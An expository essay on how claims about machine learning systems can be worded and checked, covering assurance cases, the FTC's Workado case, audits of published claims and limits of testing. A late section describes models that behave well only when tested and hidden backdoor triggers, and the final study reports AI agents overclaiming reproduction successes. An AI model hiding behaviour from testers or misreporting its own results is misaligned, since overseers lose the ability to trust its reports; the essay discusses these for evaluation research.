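# Verifiable claims about machine learning systems: stating them, judging whether they can be checked, and who must take part

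## What a verifiable claim is

A verifiable claim about a machine learning system is a statement that is precise enough to be shown false and that people can support or challenge with evidence and argument. Developers, the organisations that build these systems, make many kinds of claims, for example that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, that a translation service keeps documents private, or that a chatbot will refuse to help with a cyberattack. Buyers, patients and regulators have to decide whether to believe these claims, usually from outside the organisation. Work on making that decision easier borrows from safety engineering, auditing and computer security, and starts with the wording of the claim.

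A company might tell a hospital that its tool for marking fractures on wrist X-rays is 95 per cent accurate. That figure depends on the X-rays used in the test as well as on the tool. If 50 in every 1,000 X-rays show a fracture, software that never marks anything gets 950 right, so it is 95 per cent accurate even though it misses every fracture. Before relying on the figure, the hospital would need to know which X-rays the company used, how many showed a fracture and who decided that they did. It would also need the numbers of missed fractures and false alarms, and some assurance that the version on sale is the one the company tested.

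The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, challenged a real claim of this sort. Workado sold a detector for machine-written text and advertised it as over 98 per cent accurate. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that the model behind the detector suited only academic writing, although customers submitted marketing copy. It also alleged that the detector was right about 53 per cent of the time on non-academic text written by AI, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from advertising how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim.

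### The basic terms

A model is the part of a system that turns an input (an X-ray) into an output (fracture or no fracture). Developers collect examples and run a procedure called training, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. They keep other examples out of training to use as a test set, so results on the test set give some idea of how the model will do on new cases, provided those cases resemble the test examples.

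A metric is the quantity that sums up those results. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) gives the typical metric for classification tasks as the share of test cases that the model labels correctly. A label is right if it matches the ground truth, which is the answer the testers treat as correct. For X-rays, that is usually the reading of one or more radiologists. If they are wrong, a correct answer from the tool counts as an error.

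When the concern is missed cases, a suitable metric is sensitivity, the share of real cases that a reader catches. The review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* reports a study of Paige Prostate, an AI tool for cancer diagnosis, in which 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies. Their sensitivity rose from 88.7 per cent without the tool to 96.6 per cent with it, so they missed between 3 and 4 cancers in every 100 instead of about 11. The 96.6 per cent figure is for pathologists using the tool, so it would be a mistake to quote it for the tool alone.

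Accuracy is only one of the things developers claim. The properties that come up most often are:

- reliability: the tool keeps working on ordinary cases, including next month's;
- fairness: it does not fail one group of patients more than another;
- privacy: nobody can recover a patient's data from it;
- security: an attacker cannot steal it or tamper with its results;
- safety: using it carries an acceptably low risk of harm.

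Toreini and colleagues compared some thirty policy frameworks published up to 2019 and found broadly this set of properties, along with requirements that systems be explainable and open to audit. The properties can conflict. For instance, opening a system to auditors usually reduces privacy somewhat.

### Evidence and proof

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. Its sample claims show how much the wording matters. A checker can test "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" by comparing the protocols with the access logs, but has no comparable way to test a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, since almost any conduct could pass as consistent with it.

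A claim can be verifiable under this definition even if it is false or nobody has checked it. *Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts*, from the Australian science agency CSIRO, defines the term more narrowly, as a statement about a system, model or dataset that some verification mechanism, such as an auditor's certificate, already backs up. The broader definition is more useful to a sceptical buyer, who wants to know, before anyone has checked a claim, whether it can be checked.

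Neither definition requires mathematical proof. Engineers use such proof in formal verification, where they state a property mathematically and prove that a program has it under stated assumptions. Brundage and colleagues judged in 2020 that these methods were at an early stage for machine learning. Models were too large for the techniques, some of their components were hard to describe mathematically, and nobody had written a specification for most properties of interest. Better proving tools help with size, but they do not supply a mathematical definition of, for example, a fracture. Researchers could specify only narrow properties, such as a model's resistance to a defined kind of tampering with one given input. Formal methods worked better on the ordinary software around a model. When applied to YOLO, a widely used image recognition program, they revealed memory leaks and possible divisions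 by zero.

Most claims about machine learning systems rest on evidence that falls short of certainty, to varying degrees. A test on 1,000 X-rays leaves some doubt about how the system will do on the next 1,000. An access log is good evidence of who opened a file, unless somebody could have edited the log. A promise about future conduct is weaker still, though a contract with penalties strengthens it. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to trust claims in proportion to the evidence, rather than accept or reject them blindly.

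### From ethics principles to mechanisms

Brundage and colleagues began from dissatisfaction with ethics principles, which more than 80 AI organisations had published by then. The principles were not binding, it was often unclear what action followed from them, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following its own. Brundage and colleagues compare this with air travel, where passengers trust the laws, technologies and institutions around an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety. Competition was another reason to want claims that can be checked, because a developer that cannot check whether its rivals are taking care has a motive to take less care itself.

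The choice of claims as the unit was partly modesty. The project began with a workshop in April 2019 on trust in AI development as a whole, and the authors narrowed it during the writing, in response to reviewers, to what their expertise could cover. They ended with ten mechanisms for producing or using evidence:

- **Institutions:** auditing by third parties; red team exercises, in which people play the attacker; bounties for finding bias and safety flaws; sharing of incidents.
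- **Software:** audit trails, which record how a system was built and used; interpretability, the study of why a model gives the outputs it does; machine learning techniques that protect privacy.
- **Hardware:** secure hardware for machine learning; precise measurement of computing power used; computing power for academic researchers.

Some of the ten help only indirectly with testing a claim. Giving universities computing power, for example, lets people with no financial stake repeat a company's experiment. The authors do not think the ten would be enough, since "not all important claims admit verification". They stress that general claims are harder to check. Performance on one safety metric is fairly easy to check, but safety as a whole, which is what the public mostly cares about, is much harder.

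### Assurance cases

Safety engineers use assurance cases to build from narrow claims to broad ones. An assurance case is a documented argument that links a main claim to evidence through smaller claims. When the main claim is about safety, it is usually called a safety case. Regulators often require one before they certify a plant or a vehicle, and the claims, arguments and evidence framework is common in aviation, nuclear power and defence. In this framework, claims are statements that are true or false of a particular thing, evidence is the material that establishes facts, such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

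In an invented case for the X-ray tool, the main claim is that doctors at one named hospital miss fewer adult wrist fractures with version 3.1 as a second reader than they do alone. The claim is limited to one version, place, kind of patient and way of working. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI in robots, recommends this sort of boundary for a top-level claim.

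| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool marks fractures that doctors miss | In a test on 2,000 of the hospital's X-rays, three radiologists agreed on 200 fractures. Doctors missed 20 of them, and the tool marked 8 of those 20 |
| Doctors look again when the tool marks an X-ray | In a four-week trial, doctors reopened 380 of 400 marked X-rays |
| The hospital runs the version that the company tested | Installation records, and a matching digital fingerprint of the model file |

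The argument is that doctors reopen 95 per cent of marked X-rays, so they will look again at about 8 of their 20 misses. If the second look corrects those, 12 misses remain.

The main claim could be false even if all three subclaims are true. Doctors who know that a second reader will follow may take less care over the first reading. If that raised their initial misses from 20 to 35, at the same rates they would recover 13 and still miss 22, more than the 20 they miss working alone. The argument assumes that doctors remain as careful when they have a second reader, and the table has no evidence for this. Finding such gaps is a main reason to write the argument down.

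Researchers can design studies to avoid this problem. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes a trial of Paige Prostate in Britain's National Health Service. The trial covered 1,613 cases at three sites, 1,049 of them with AI assistance. The first phase used no AI and served as a baseline. In the next two phases, pathologists locked their own reports before they saw the tool's output, so the unaided readings stayed on record for comparison.

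An argument can easily be weaker than its numbers make it look, as one published safety case shows. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined a government pilot in which a language model replaced one of two people scoring suppliers' bids. Bids have no correct score to check against, so the researchers claimed only that a person with the AI was at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency was 2.8 per cent for the mixed pair and 3.0 per cent for the human pair, both below a preset limit of 5 per cent.

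Comparing with the existing process is sensible when ground truth is missing. But the argument relies on figures that measure agreement, while the main claim also covers safety and fairness, and two reviewers can agree on an unfair score. The limit is also too loose, because a pair with 4 per cent inconsistency would pass it and still do worse than the two humans.

Having an assurance case is not evidence of quality. The current international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), specifies the terms and overall structure but not the notation. An earlier edition, summarised in BSI's *Systems and software engineering*, required only that the contents and structure exist, not that the contents be good.

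### Systems, processes and organisations

Two of the subclaims in the X-ray example are about the tool, and one is about the people using it. Many claims that buyers encounter are about neither, so it helps to identify what a claim is about before asking whether it is true.

"Version 3.1 marks 90 per cent of the fractures in this test set" is a claim about a system, and a checker can test it by running the system. "Two radiologists independently labelled every training image" is a claim about a development process, which records and interviews might settle but running the system will not. "We never release a version that our safety officer has rejected" is a claim about an organisation, and checking it takes release records, the officer's decisions and probably a private talk with the officer. In the assurance case for a digital twin of UK airspace (a computer model kept in step with the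 real traffic), *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) provides for claims about both the system's technical properties and the governance of its design.

Problems arise when people use evidence for one kind of claim to support another. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill, White and colleagues (2025) point out that regulatory approval gives confidence in how developers built a medical system, but the way a hospital fits the system into its routines can create new hazards.

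People can make the same mistake when they judge a company by one of its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion about the whole drawn from a part. An auditor may find a company's flagship product well controlled and never see an internal model with wider permissions. Or the public service may have strong protections while the stored model files have weak ones, and a thief who takes the files can run the model without any protections. In both cases the finding about the product is correct, but it doesn't justify the same conclusion about the company.

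### True claims and trustworthy systems

Toreini and colleagues call a system trustworthy when its properties justify people in trusting it. A true claim establishes one property, usually one the developer chose. The X-ray company could prove beyond reasonable doubt that it encrypts every image it receives. That would be valuable to a hospital, but the hospital would still know nothing about missed fractures. If Workado had advertised 98 per cent accuracy on academic essays and proved it, that would not have helped customers who were checking marketing copy.

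Brundage and colleagues add considerations that no test of a system will capture, such as a developer's values, whether it involves the people its systems affect, and what recourse those people have when something goes wrong. They also doubt that people will check a claim just because it can be checked. Consumers who say they care about privacy often pick the convenient product anyway, and the communities that bear most of the harm may lack the power to force a correction even after someone has shown a claim to be false. Brundage and colleagues therefore want regulation that makes developers produce evidence on their important claims.

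## Writing a claim that can be checked

A company that sells software for sorting job applications might advertise that its tool is fair to women. Nobody can test that claim as it stands, but the company can make it testable by filling in nine fields: the system and version, the property, the metric, the population of cases, the threshold, the test conditions, the ground truth, the uncertainty, and the date and expiry.

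### The nine fields

The first entry is the exact system, such as version 4.2 with its default settings. Without it, the company can update the model in June and keep quoting a figure from March. The entry includes the settings because customers often get a model with added filters and standing instructions. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) warn in *Position* that tests often cover a different system from the one people use.

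The next step is to define the property. "Fair" could mean that the tool shortlists men and women at the same rate, or that it shortlists qualified men and qualified women at the same rate. These meanings can conflict. If 60 per cent of the men who apply are qualified and 40 per cent of the women, a tool that shortlists every qualified applicant and nobody else is fair in the second sense but not the first. A company that doesn't define "fair" in advance can pick a meaning after seeing the results. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly the developer claims, what the developer tested, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim.

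Suppose the company chooses the second meaning. It still needs a metric, because the same results can look good or bad depending on how the two rates are compared. If a tool shortlists 10 per cent of qualified men and 6 per cent of qualified women, the gap is only 4 percentage points, but a qualified man is two-thirds more likely to be shortlisted. The company decides to report the gap in percentage points, and a buyer who prefers the ratio can at least see which metric it used.

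The population is the set of cases the claim covers, here applicants for shop manager jobs in Britain. If the company leaves it out, readers will assume the result holds for engineers and nurses too. The entry should also list any cases the testers dropped. Vladimirova and colleagues point out that many fairness audits of chatbots discard the requests the model refused, and so miss any tendency to refuse some groups more than others.

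Without a threshold, the company can call almost any result a success. It should fix the number before the test, say a gap of no more than 5 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 17 published claims that a compressed language model, a version made smaller to cut running costs, performs as well as the original. The audit checked whether each claim had a margin that could have been set before the evaluation, and whether the evaluation was large enough to detect the difference dismissed as negligible. A claim can be correct and still fail the second test, because the evidence would have looked much the same had the claim been false. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* similarly asks the large AI companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

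Test conditions alone can determine the result. Vladimirova and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write about people from four groups (Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women) and measured how often stereotyped keywords appeared. The rate was above 5 per cent for all four groups when the model continued a story, but for none of them when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor who used only one kind of prompt could have reported that the model exceeded 5 per cent for every group or for no group, and either report would have been accurate. For the screening tool, the conditions include whether the applications still had names on them and how many people the tool could shortlist.

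The ground truth needs an entry because somebody has to decide which candidates were qualified. If recruiters decide and they undervalue women's experience, they will leave good female candidates out of the qualified group. A tool with the same bias would reject those women, and the test wouldn't count the rejections as mistakes. A reader who knows who the judges were and what they could see can at least consider this possibility.

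Suppose the tool shortlists 74 per cent of qualified men and 72 per cent of qualified women in a test. If the company tested 200 of each, the true gap could plausibly be almost 11 points. With 2,000 of each, it is unlikely to be more than 4.8 points. If the company reports only "a gap of 2 points", readers can't tell how uncertain that figure is.

Finally, the claim needs a date and an expiry, since applicants, jobs and software all change. The finished version might read:

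> Version 4.2, at its default settings, shortlists qualified male and female applicants for shop manager jobs in Britain at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart. In March 2026 we ran it on the full applications, including names, of 2,000 men and 2,000 women. Two recruiters who could not see the tool's choices had judged all the applicants qualified. It shortlisted 74 per cent of the men and 72 per cent of the women (95 per cent interval for the gap: −0.8 to 4.8 points). This claim expires in March 2027, or earlier if we change the model or its settings.

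This claim is much longer than "fair to women", but an employer who doubts it knows which version to run, whose applications to run it on, and what result would prove the company wrong.

### How published claims measure up

Few published claims come with this much detail. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The audit assessed whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. On a custom six-field rubric, 21 per cent of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. Claims failed mainly because their wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incompletely described, or outsiders lacked access to the context of the evaluation.

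Developers could fix the first two causes by writing more carefully. The third is harder to fix, because outsiders can't rerun an evaluation on a secret test set, however well the claim is worded. Some claims that failed the audit may therefore still be verifiable in the broader sense, by an auditor with the right access.

The audit is a proof of concept, and its main figure is rough. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, sampling error alone would give a range of about 13 to 33 per cent for the true share. Claims from the same document probably share its faults, which widens the range further. The figure also depends on the rubric, and there is no agreed one. Other researchers have designed their own. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), for example, provides templates built around evidence, thresholds, safeguards and public accountability.

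A larger audit had somewhat better results, though it measured something different. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated how well documents supported 412 claims from 68 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from the benchmarking project HELM. On a three-point scale, 38.1 per cent of the claims were well supported and 20.1 per cent were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated. The 38 per cent is not comparable with the smaller audit's 21 per cent of good claims, but most claims fell short in both audits.

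### Four signals for a published score

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that automatically looks for some of the same gaps, which are slow to find by reading claims one at a time. The tool collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, mostly language models, on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with scoring rules). The project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, describes each missing field as "a claim not made". The tool attaches four signals to the results and lets readers judge the results themselves.

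The **reproducibility** signal flags scores reported without the settings needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary test, the tool checks for two settings: the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, it checks for three more entries, including the software that runs the agent. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none. The signal does not cover hardware or random seeds, so a result that passes may still not be reproducible.

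**Completeness** measures how much explanation accompanies a score, such as what the benchmark measures, how the scoring works and what the known limitations are. The tool checks 28 fields for each benchmark, gives partial credit when only some of a field's items are present, and averages the results. The median benchmark scored 10.7 per cent, or about 3 fields out of 28. This low median partly reflects gaps in the database, because the tool draws much of its information from automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks on which people have tested OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a description score 93 per cent and the rest 11 per cent. A benchmark's own paper may therefore explain it well even when its completeness score is low.

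**Provenance** shows whether the developer or somebody else reported a score, and whether anyone has reported a second one, so readers can identify figures that come only from the developer. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, there was only one reporter. The signal depends on reporters describing their relationship to the developer honestly. *Audit Cards* (2025) would add the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model, which most of the evaluation reports it reviewed omitted.

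The tool raises a **comparability** flag when two scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5 per cent of the metric's range, which can mean that they don't measure the same thing. Three organisations reported results for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. For Llama 3.2 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9 per cent and another 61.8. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. The version field is meant to prevent this ambiguity. Of the 181 groups of results with several reporters, more than half exceeded the limit. However, the limit is the same for every metric and size of test, so on a small benchmark chance variation alone could trigger the flag.

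These tools descend from the model card, a document to accompany a model, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Model cards spread widely and encouraged developers to report results for separate groups of people. But they describe the model, and Vladimirova and colleagues argue that neither they nor similar formats systematically cover the test itself, including the choice of prompts, the scoring and the treatment of refusals. Evaluation Cards focus instead on the individual score. They cover only language models, so an employer could not look up a screening tool there, but could ask its seller the same four questions.

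### The Workado claim

Most of the nine fields were vague or missing in Workado's advertisements. The company, then called Content at Scale AI, offered limited use of its AI Content Detector for free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 it also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company promised on its website to predict "with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated", and listed ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard among the sources the detector could recognise. It also said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

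Students in Norway built the model Workado used. They made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. The students then tested the model on academic text, on other text and on a mixture, and published all the results. Workado advertised the figure for academic text as if it applied to all text, and ran no tests of its own on the kinds of text its customers submitted.

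The students' results on non-academic text were much worse. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written text was 74.5 per cent, and the model identified only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written text. The FTC confused these two metrics in its press release, which gave 53 per cent as the accuracy on general-purpose content and quoted an official who compared the product to a coin toss. If half the mix was human-written and both figures came from the same test, the model correctly identified about 96 per cent of the human text (53.2 and 95.8 average 74.5), whereas a coin toss would correctly identify about half.

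Different customers need different figures. A marketer who wanted to know whether a search engine would spot AI-written copy needed the 53 per cent figure, which was dismal. A student afraid of a false accusation needed to know how often the detector flagged human writing, and the advertised figure did not give that rate.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, covers any product of the company that detects AI-generated or altered content, and runs for 20 years. It bars misleading claims about how well such a product works as well as unsupported ones. Workado needs its evidence when it first makes a claim and again each time it repeats it, and the evidence must be timely, which works as a kind of expiry date. The company must also:

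- keep its test data and protocols, with its reasons for choosing the metrics;
- keep records of where the test data came from, how it avoided overlap with the training data, and why the data suits the expected uses;
- keep any tests or complaints that call a claim into question;
- email its customers about the settlement;
- report on its compliance after one year, and annually for three years after that.

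The order requires no payment, though each later violation could cost up to $53,088.

The FTC's order does not make Workado's evidence public. The FTC's analysis of the proposed order described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the issued order has no such provision. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt with the conduct. The FTC can therefore inspect the evidence behind a future claim, but customers still have to trust the company.

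A testable version of the claim would have needed something in every field. The thresholds and test details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Field | In the advertisements | In a testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | "AI Content Detector" | Detector version 2.0, default settings |
| Property | Tells human from AI text | Flags AI-written posts and passes human-written ones |
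| Metric | "Accuracy" | Share of AI posts flagged, and share of human posts wrongly flagged |
| Population | "Your content" | English marketing posts of 300 to 1,000 words, with the AI posts drawn equally from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard |
| Threshold | 98.3 per cent, from tests on academic text | At least 90 per cent of AI posts flagged, at most 2 per cent of human posts |
| Test conditions | None | Whole posts, unedited, submitted once through the public website |
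| Ground truth | None | Testers generate the AI posts themselves, and take human posts published before 2019 |
| Uncertainty | None | 1,000 posts of each kind, with both limits met after allowing for chance at the 95 per cent level |
| Date and expiry | "Now" | Tested October 2023, lapses after six months or when the detector or any of the four chatbots changes |

The advertisement could still be short, such as "Flags at least 90% of AI-written marketing posts and at most 2% of human ones", with a link to the rest. If the model did as badly on these posts as on the students' non-academic text, it would flag about 532 of the 1,000 AI posts. The claim requires more than 900, so an afternoon's test would have shown it to be false.

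A critic could still object to some choices in the table, such as using posts from before 2019 as the human examples. Those posts were almost certainly written by people, but they may differ in subject and style from what customers write now. Paying writers to produce new posts under supervision would avoid that problem but cost more. Writing the choice down lets a customer object to it.

### True and useless claims

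A company that has to be precise may settle for a claim that is easy to prove but useless to its customers. For example, a figure for academic text alone would have been useless to Workado's customers. *Don't Trust the Process* goes further and argues that verifiability can undermine accountability.

Vague wording does not avoid this danger. Workado's evidence was narrow, and its slogan hid this. If the words "research abstracts" had appeared beside the number, a marketer could have seen that the evidence came from a different kind of writing and kept the $49. The law can also help, at least when a claim is true but leaves a false impression. The FTC's order requires that claims have proof and do not mislead.

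Buyers are better protected if they fill in some of the fields themselves. An employer can specify the population (the people who apply for its own jobs) and the largest gap it would accept, and ask the company to meet those terms. The company then has much less room to pick an easy target. Large employers and hospitals have the leverage to do this, but someone paying a monthly subscription doesn't, and depends on regulators or consumer groups to ask for useful claims.

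Selective reporting is harder to deal with. In the stereotype experiment, a developer could have run all four kinds of prompt and published only the personnel memos, with every field filled in correctly. A reader could not tell from the claim that the other three tests had been run. The usual remedy is to publish the test plan in advance and then report the result of every planned test. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to such a plan, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks.

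## Judging whether a claim can be checked at all

A developer can word a claim precisely and still leave everyone else unable to check it. For example, one private email in the training data would refute the claim "Our chatbot never learned from a private email," but a customer can't search that data. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a developer can meet the letter of a statute with its own paperwork even when independent checkers can't test the underlying claim.

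It therefore pays to ask whether a check could succeed before paying for one. Nine questions do most of the work, each with a point at which to stop:

1. Is the property defined well enough to measure? Stop if competent people would disagree about whether a given result counts.
2. Does ground truth exist, and who supplies it? Stop if only the developer or the system itself can say which answers are right.
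3. Can the checker sample the relevant cases? Stop if nobody can list them or find enough of them.
4. What access does the check need? Stop if the developer won't grant it.
5. Can another party rerun the test? Stop if the result depends on something only the developer has.
6. What must stay confidential? Stop if the essential evidence is something no checker may see.
7. Could the party under test cheat? Stop if it could change the result without much risk of discovery.
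8. What does the check cost? Stop if it costs more than a wrong decision would.
9. Will the result still hold on publication? Stop if the system will have changed by then.

A claim that can't be checked goes back to the developer, who can reword it or provide more access. If the developer does neither, a buyer should treat the claim as unsupported, but not as false.

### Requirements that resist testing

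Engineers normally test a product against written requirements, which are hard to write for learned systems. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, give several reasons. The range of things a camera might see is too large to describe formally, so requirements use phrases like "always yield to traffic on the left", which don't define yielding or cover a car half hidden by a hedge. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement to the lines of code that meet it and test those lines. In a neural network, they can usually trace it only to the whole network or to a broad body of training data. Nobody can guarantee that the network will meet even a clear requirement every time. If it keeps learning, its behaviour can also drift from the written requirements.

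Bloomfield and colleagues recommend setting a threshold of acceptable performance as clearly as possible and justifying any shortfall. For example, "detects pedestrians" becomes "detects 99.9 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight", which a checker can test. Somebody must still argue that missing one pedestrian in 1,000 is tolerable, and that takes expertise in risk as well as in machine learning.

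Some properties have no agreed measure. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, contrast accuracy with explainability. A diagnosis is right or wrong, but two clinicians may disagree about whether the same explanation of it is sound. There is therefore no agreed way to check a claim that a tool "explains its findings". A narrower claim could be checked, for instance that eight out of ten radiologists could tell from the explanation which part of the X-ray prompted the result.

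Ground truth is sometimes permanently unavailable. If a bank's model turns down a loan applicant, nobody will learn whether she would have repaid. More often it can be obtained, but only with effort. *Refereed Learning* (2025), a paper on checking models' performance, notes that the standard method, measuring errors on a large sample, can require too many correct answers and too many queries to the model. Less demanding methods exist, but they provide weaker evidence. *No Free Checker* (2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging whether a robot has done its task, using people, fixed rules, other learned models or the robot's own model. The closer the judge is to the model under test, the less time and effort a verdict takes, and the harder it is to show that the verdict reflects real performance. For example, a robot's own estimate that it has folded a shirt takes almost no effort to obtain,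 but it gives a buyer little evidence that the shirt is folded.

Sampling fails when the cases that matter are rare in the test but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. If one test case in 10,000 has snow in it, a random test of 1,000 cases has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. It takes about 30,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one. Srivastava proves that better analysis of the results cannot solve this problem. If the car might fail on every snowy trip or on none, no method of estimating this owner's failure rate from those 1,000 results can guarantee an average error below about 23 percentage points. A tester who thinks of snow can seek out snowy cases, so the result matters most for conditions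 that nobody has thought of.

### Four kinds of access

A checker with **queries only** sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it yields evidence about the actual system rather than a description of it. Queries can show how often the system errs on given cases, or that it can do something, but they don't show which part of the system produced an output. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, which wouldn't protect a stolen copy of the model.

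**Model internals** include the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that testers with access to these can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it has a dormant harmful ability.

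A model's internals can also reveal information that its output does not. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple detectors that read a model's activations caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. But if 10 answers in 10,000 are deceptive, such a detector will flag about 10 deceptive answers and 100 honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu think that methods for reading internals are not yet mature enough to prove that a model has no hidden aims.

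**Training data and code** show how the developers made the model. Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories explain in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that many of the developers' choices are hard to work out from the finished product. A checker who has the data can look for test cases that leaked into the training set, or compare the training cases with the ones customers have. With the code as well, the checker can retrain the model independently. These checks assume that the files are the ones the developer really used, but a developer could hand over a clean dataset without disclosing a second one.

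**Records and interviews with staff** are the main evidence for claims about an organisation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues list incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, along with interviews to cover what nobody wrote down. For example, an engineer may mention a second dataset that is missing from the records. Records and interviews are poor evidence of how the model behaves, since the staff may not know.

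### Why queries leave some claims undecided

A model that behaves well only when tested produces the same test record as a model that always behaves well. Much of Seth and Sankarapu's argument depends on this. If a checker has only the test record, more skilful questioning helps only if it provokes the bad behaviour.

Srivastava makes the point mathematically, using a model with an internal switch that certain inputs turn on. When the switch is off, the model gives the same answers as a safe model. If the triggering inputs are scattered at random and make up one in a billion, a checker who asks a million questions has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting one, even if they choose each question based on earlier answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer could also build a trigger that no outsider could find with any practical amount of computing, but that anyone with the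 key could set off at will.

These worst-case theorems prove that such a model is possible, but they give little indication of how likely a given product is to be one. Querying works well for ordinary mistakes that occur at a steady rate. The theorems matter when there is some reason to suspect concealment by the developer or by the model itself.

Access to the model's internals overcomes the limit only if the checker has a probe, a detector that recognises the switch from the model's activations. In Srivastava's bound, a checker whose probe is right 60 per cent of the time needs 16 times as many samples as one whose probe is right 90 per cent of the time.

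### Rerunning other people's results

*The Testability Gap* (2026) examined 59 systems that combine a language model with a "cognitive architecture", a set of components modelled on faculties such as memory, and found that 22 per cent offered no entry point for verification, leaving outsiders nothing to rerun. Even when the code and data are public, rerunning an experiment takes skill. Somebody has to install the right software, repair code that no longer runs and work out settings that the original team did not report.

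AI agents could make this much less work. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do it on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, the researchers set in advance one result to reproduce, how close an agent had to come, and a time limit of up to 96 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. Four agents each tried once to reproduce each result. A separate language model graded the runs from their logs and outputs, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders' verdicts.

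| What the papers' authors released | Papers | Best agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| Data, no code | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

Across all four agents, 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. In another 76, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the permitted margin. In 63 it rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper, in 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file. Computing time was rarely the problem, as failed attempts used only 29 per cent of their budget on average. The agents were also unreliable judges of their own results, claiming 128 successes. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, of which the grader confirmed 10.

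Salunkhe and colleagues didn't have a person repeat the experiments, so they can't tell whether the agent, the paper, or chance differences in hardware and random starting values caused the 76 near misses. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the best agents can probably do better than the table shows.

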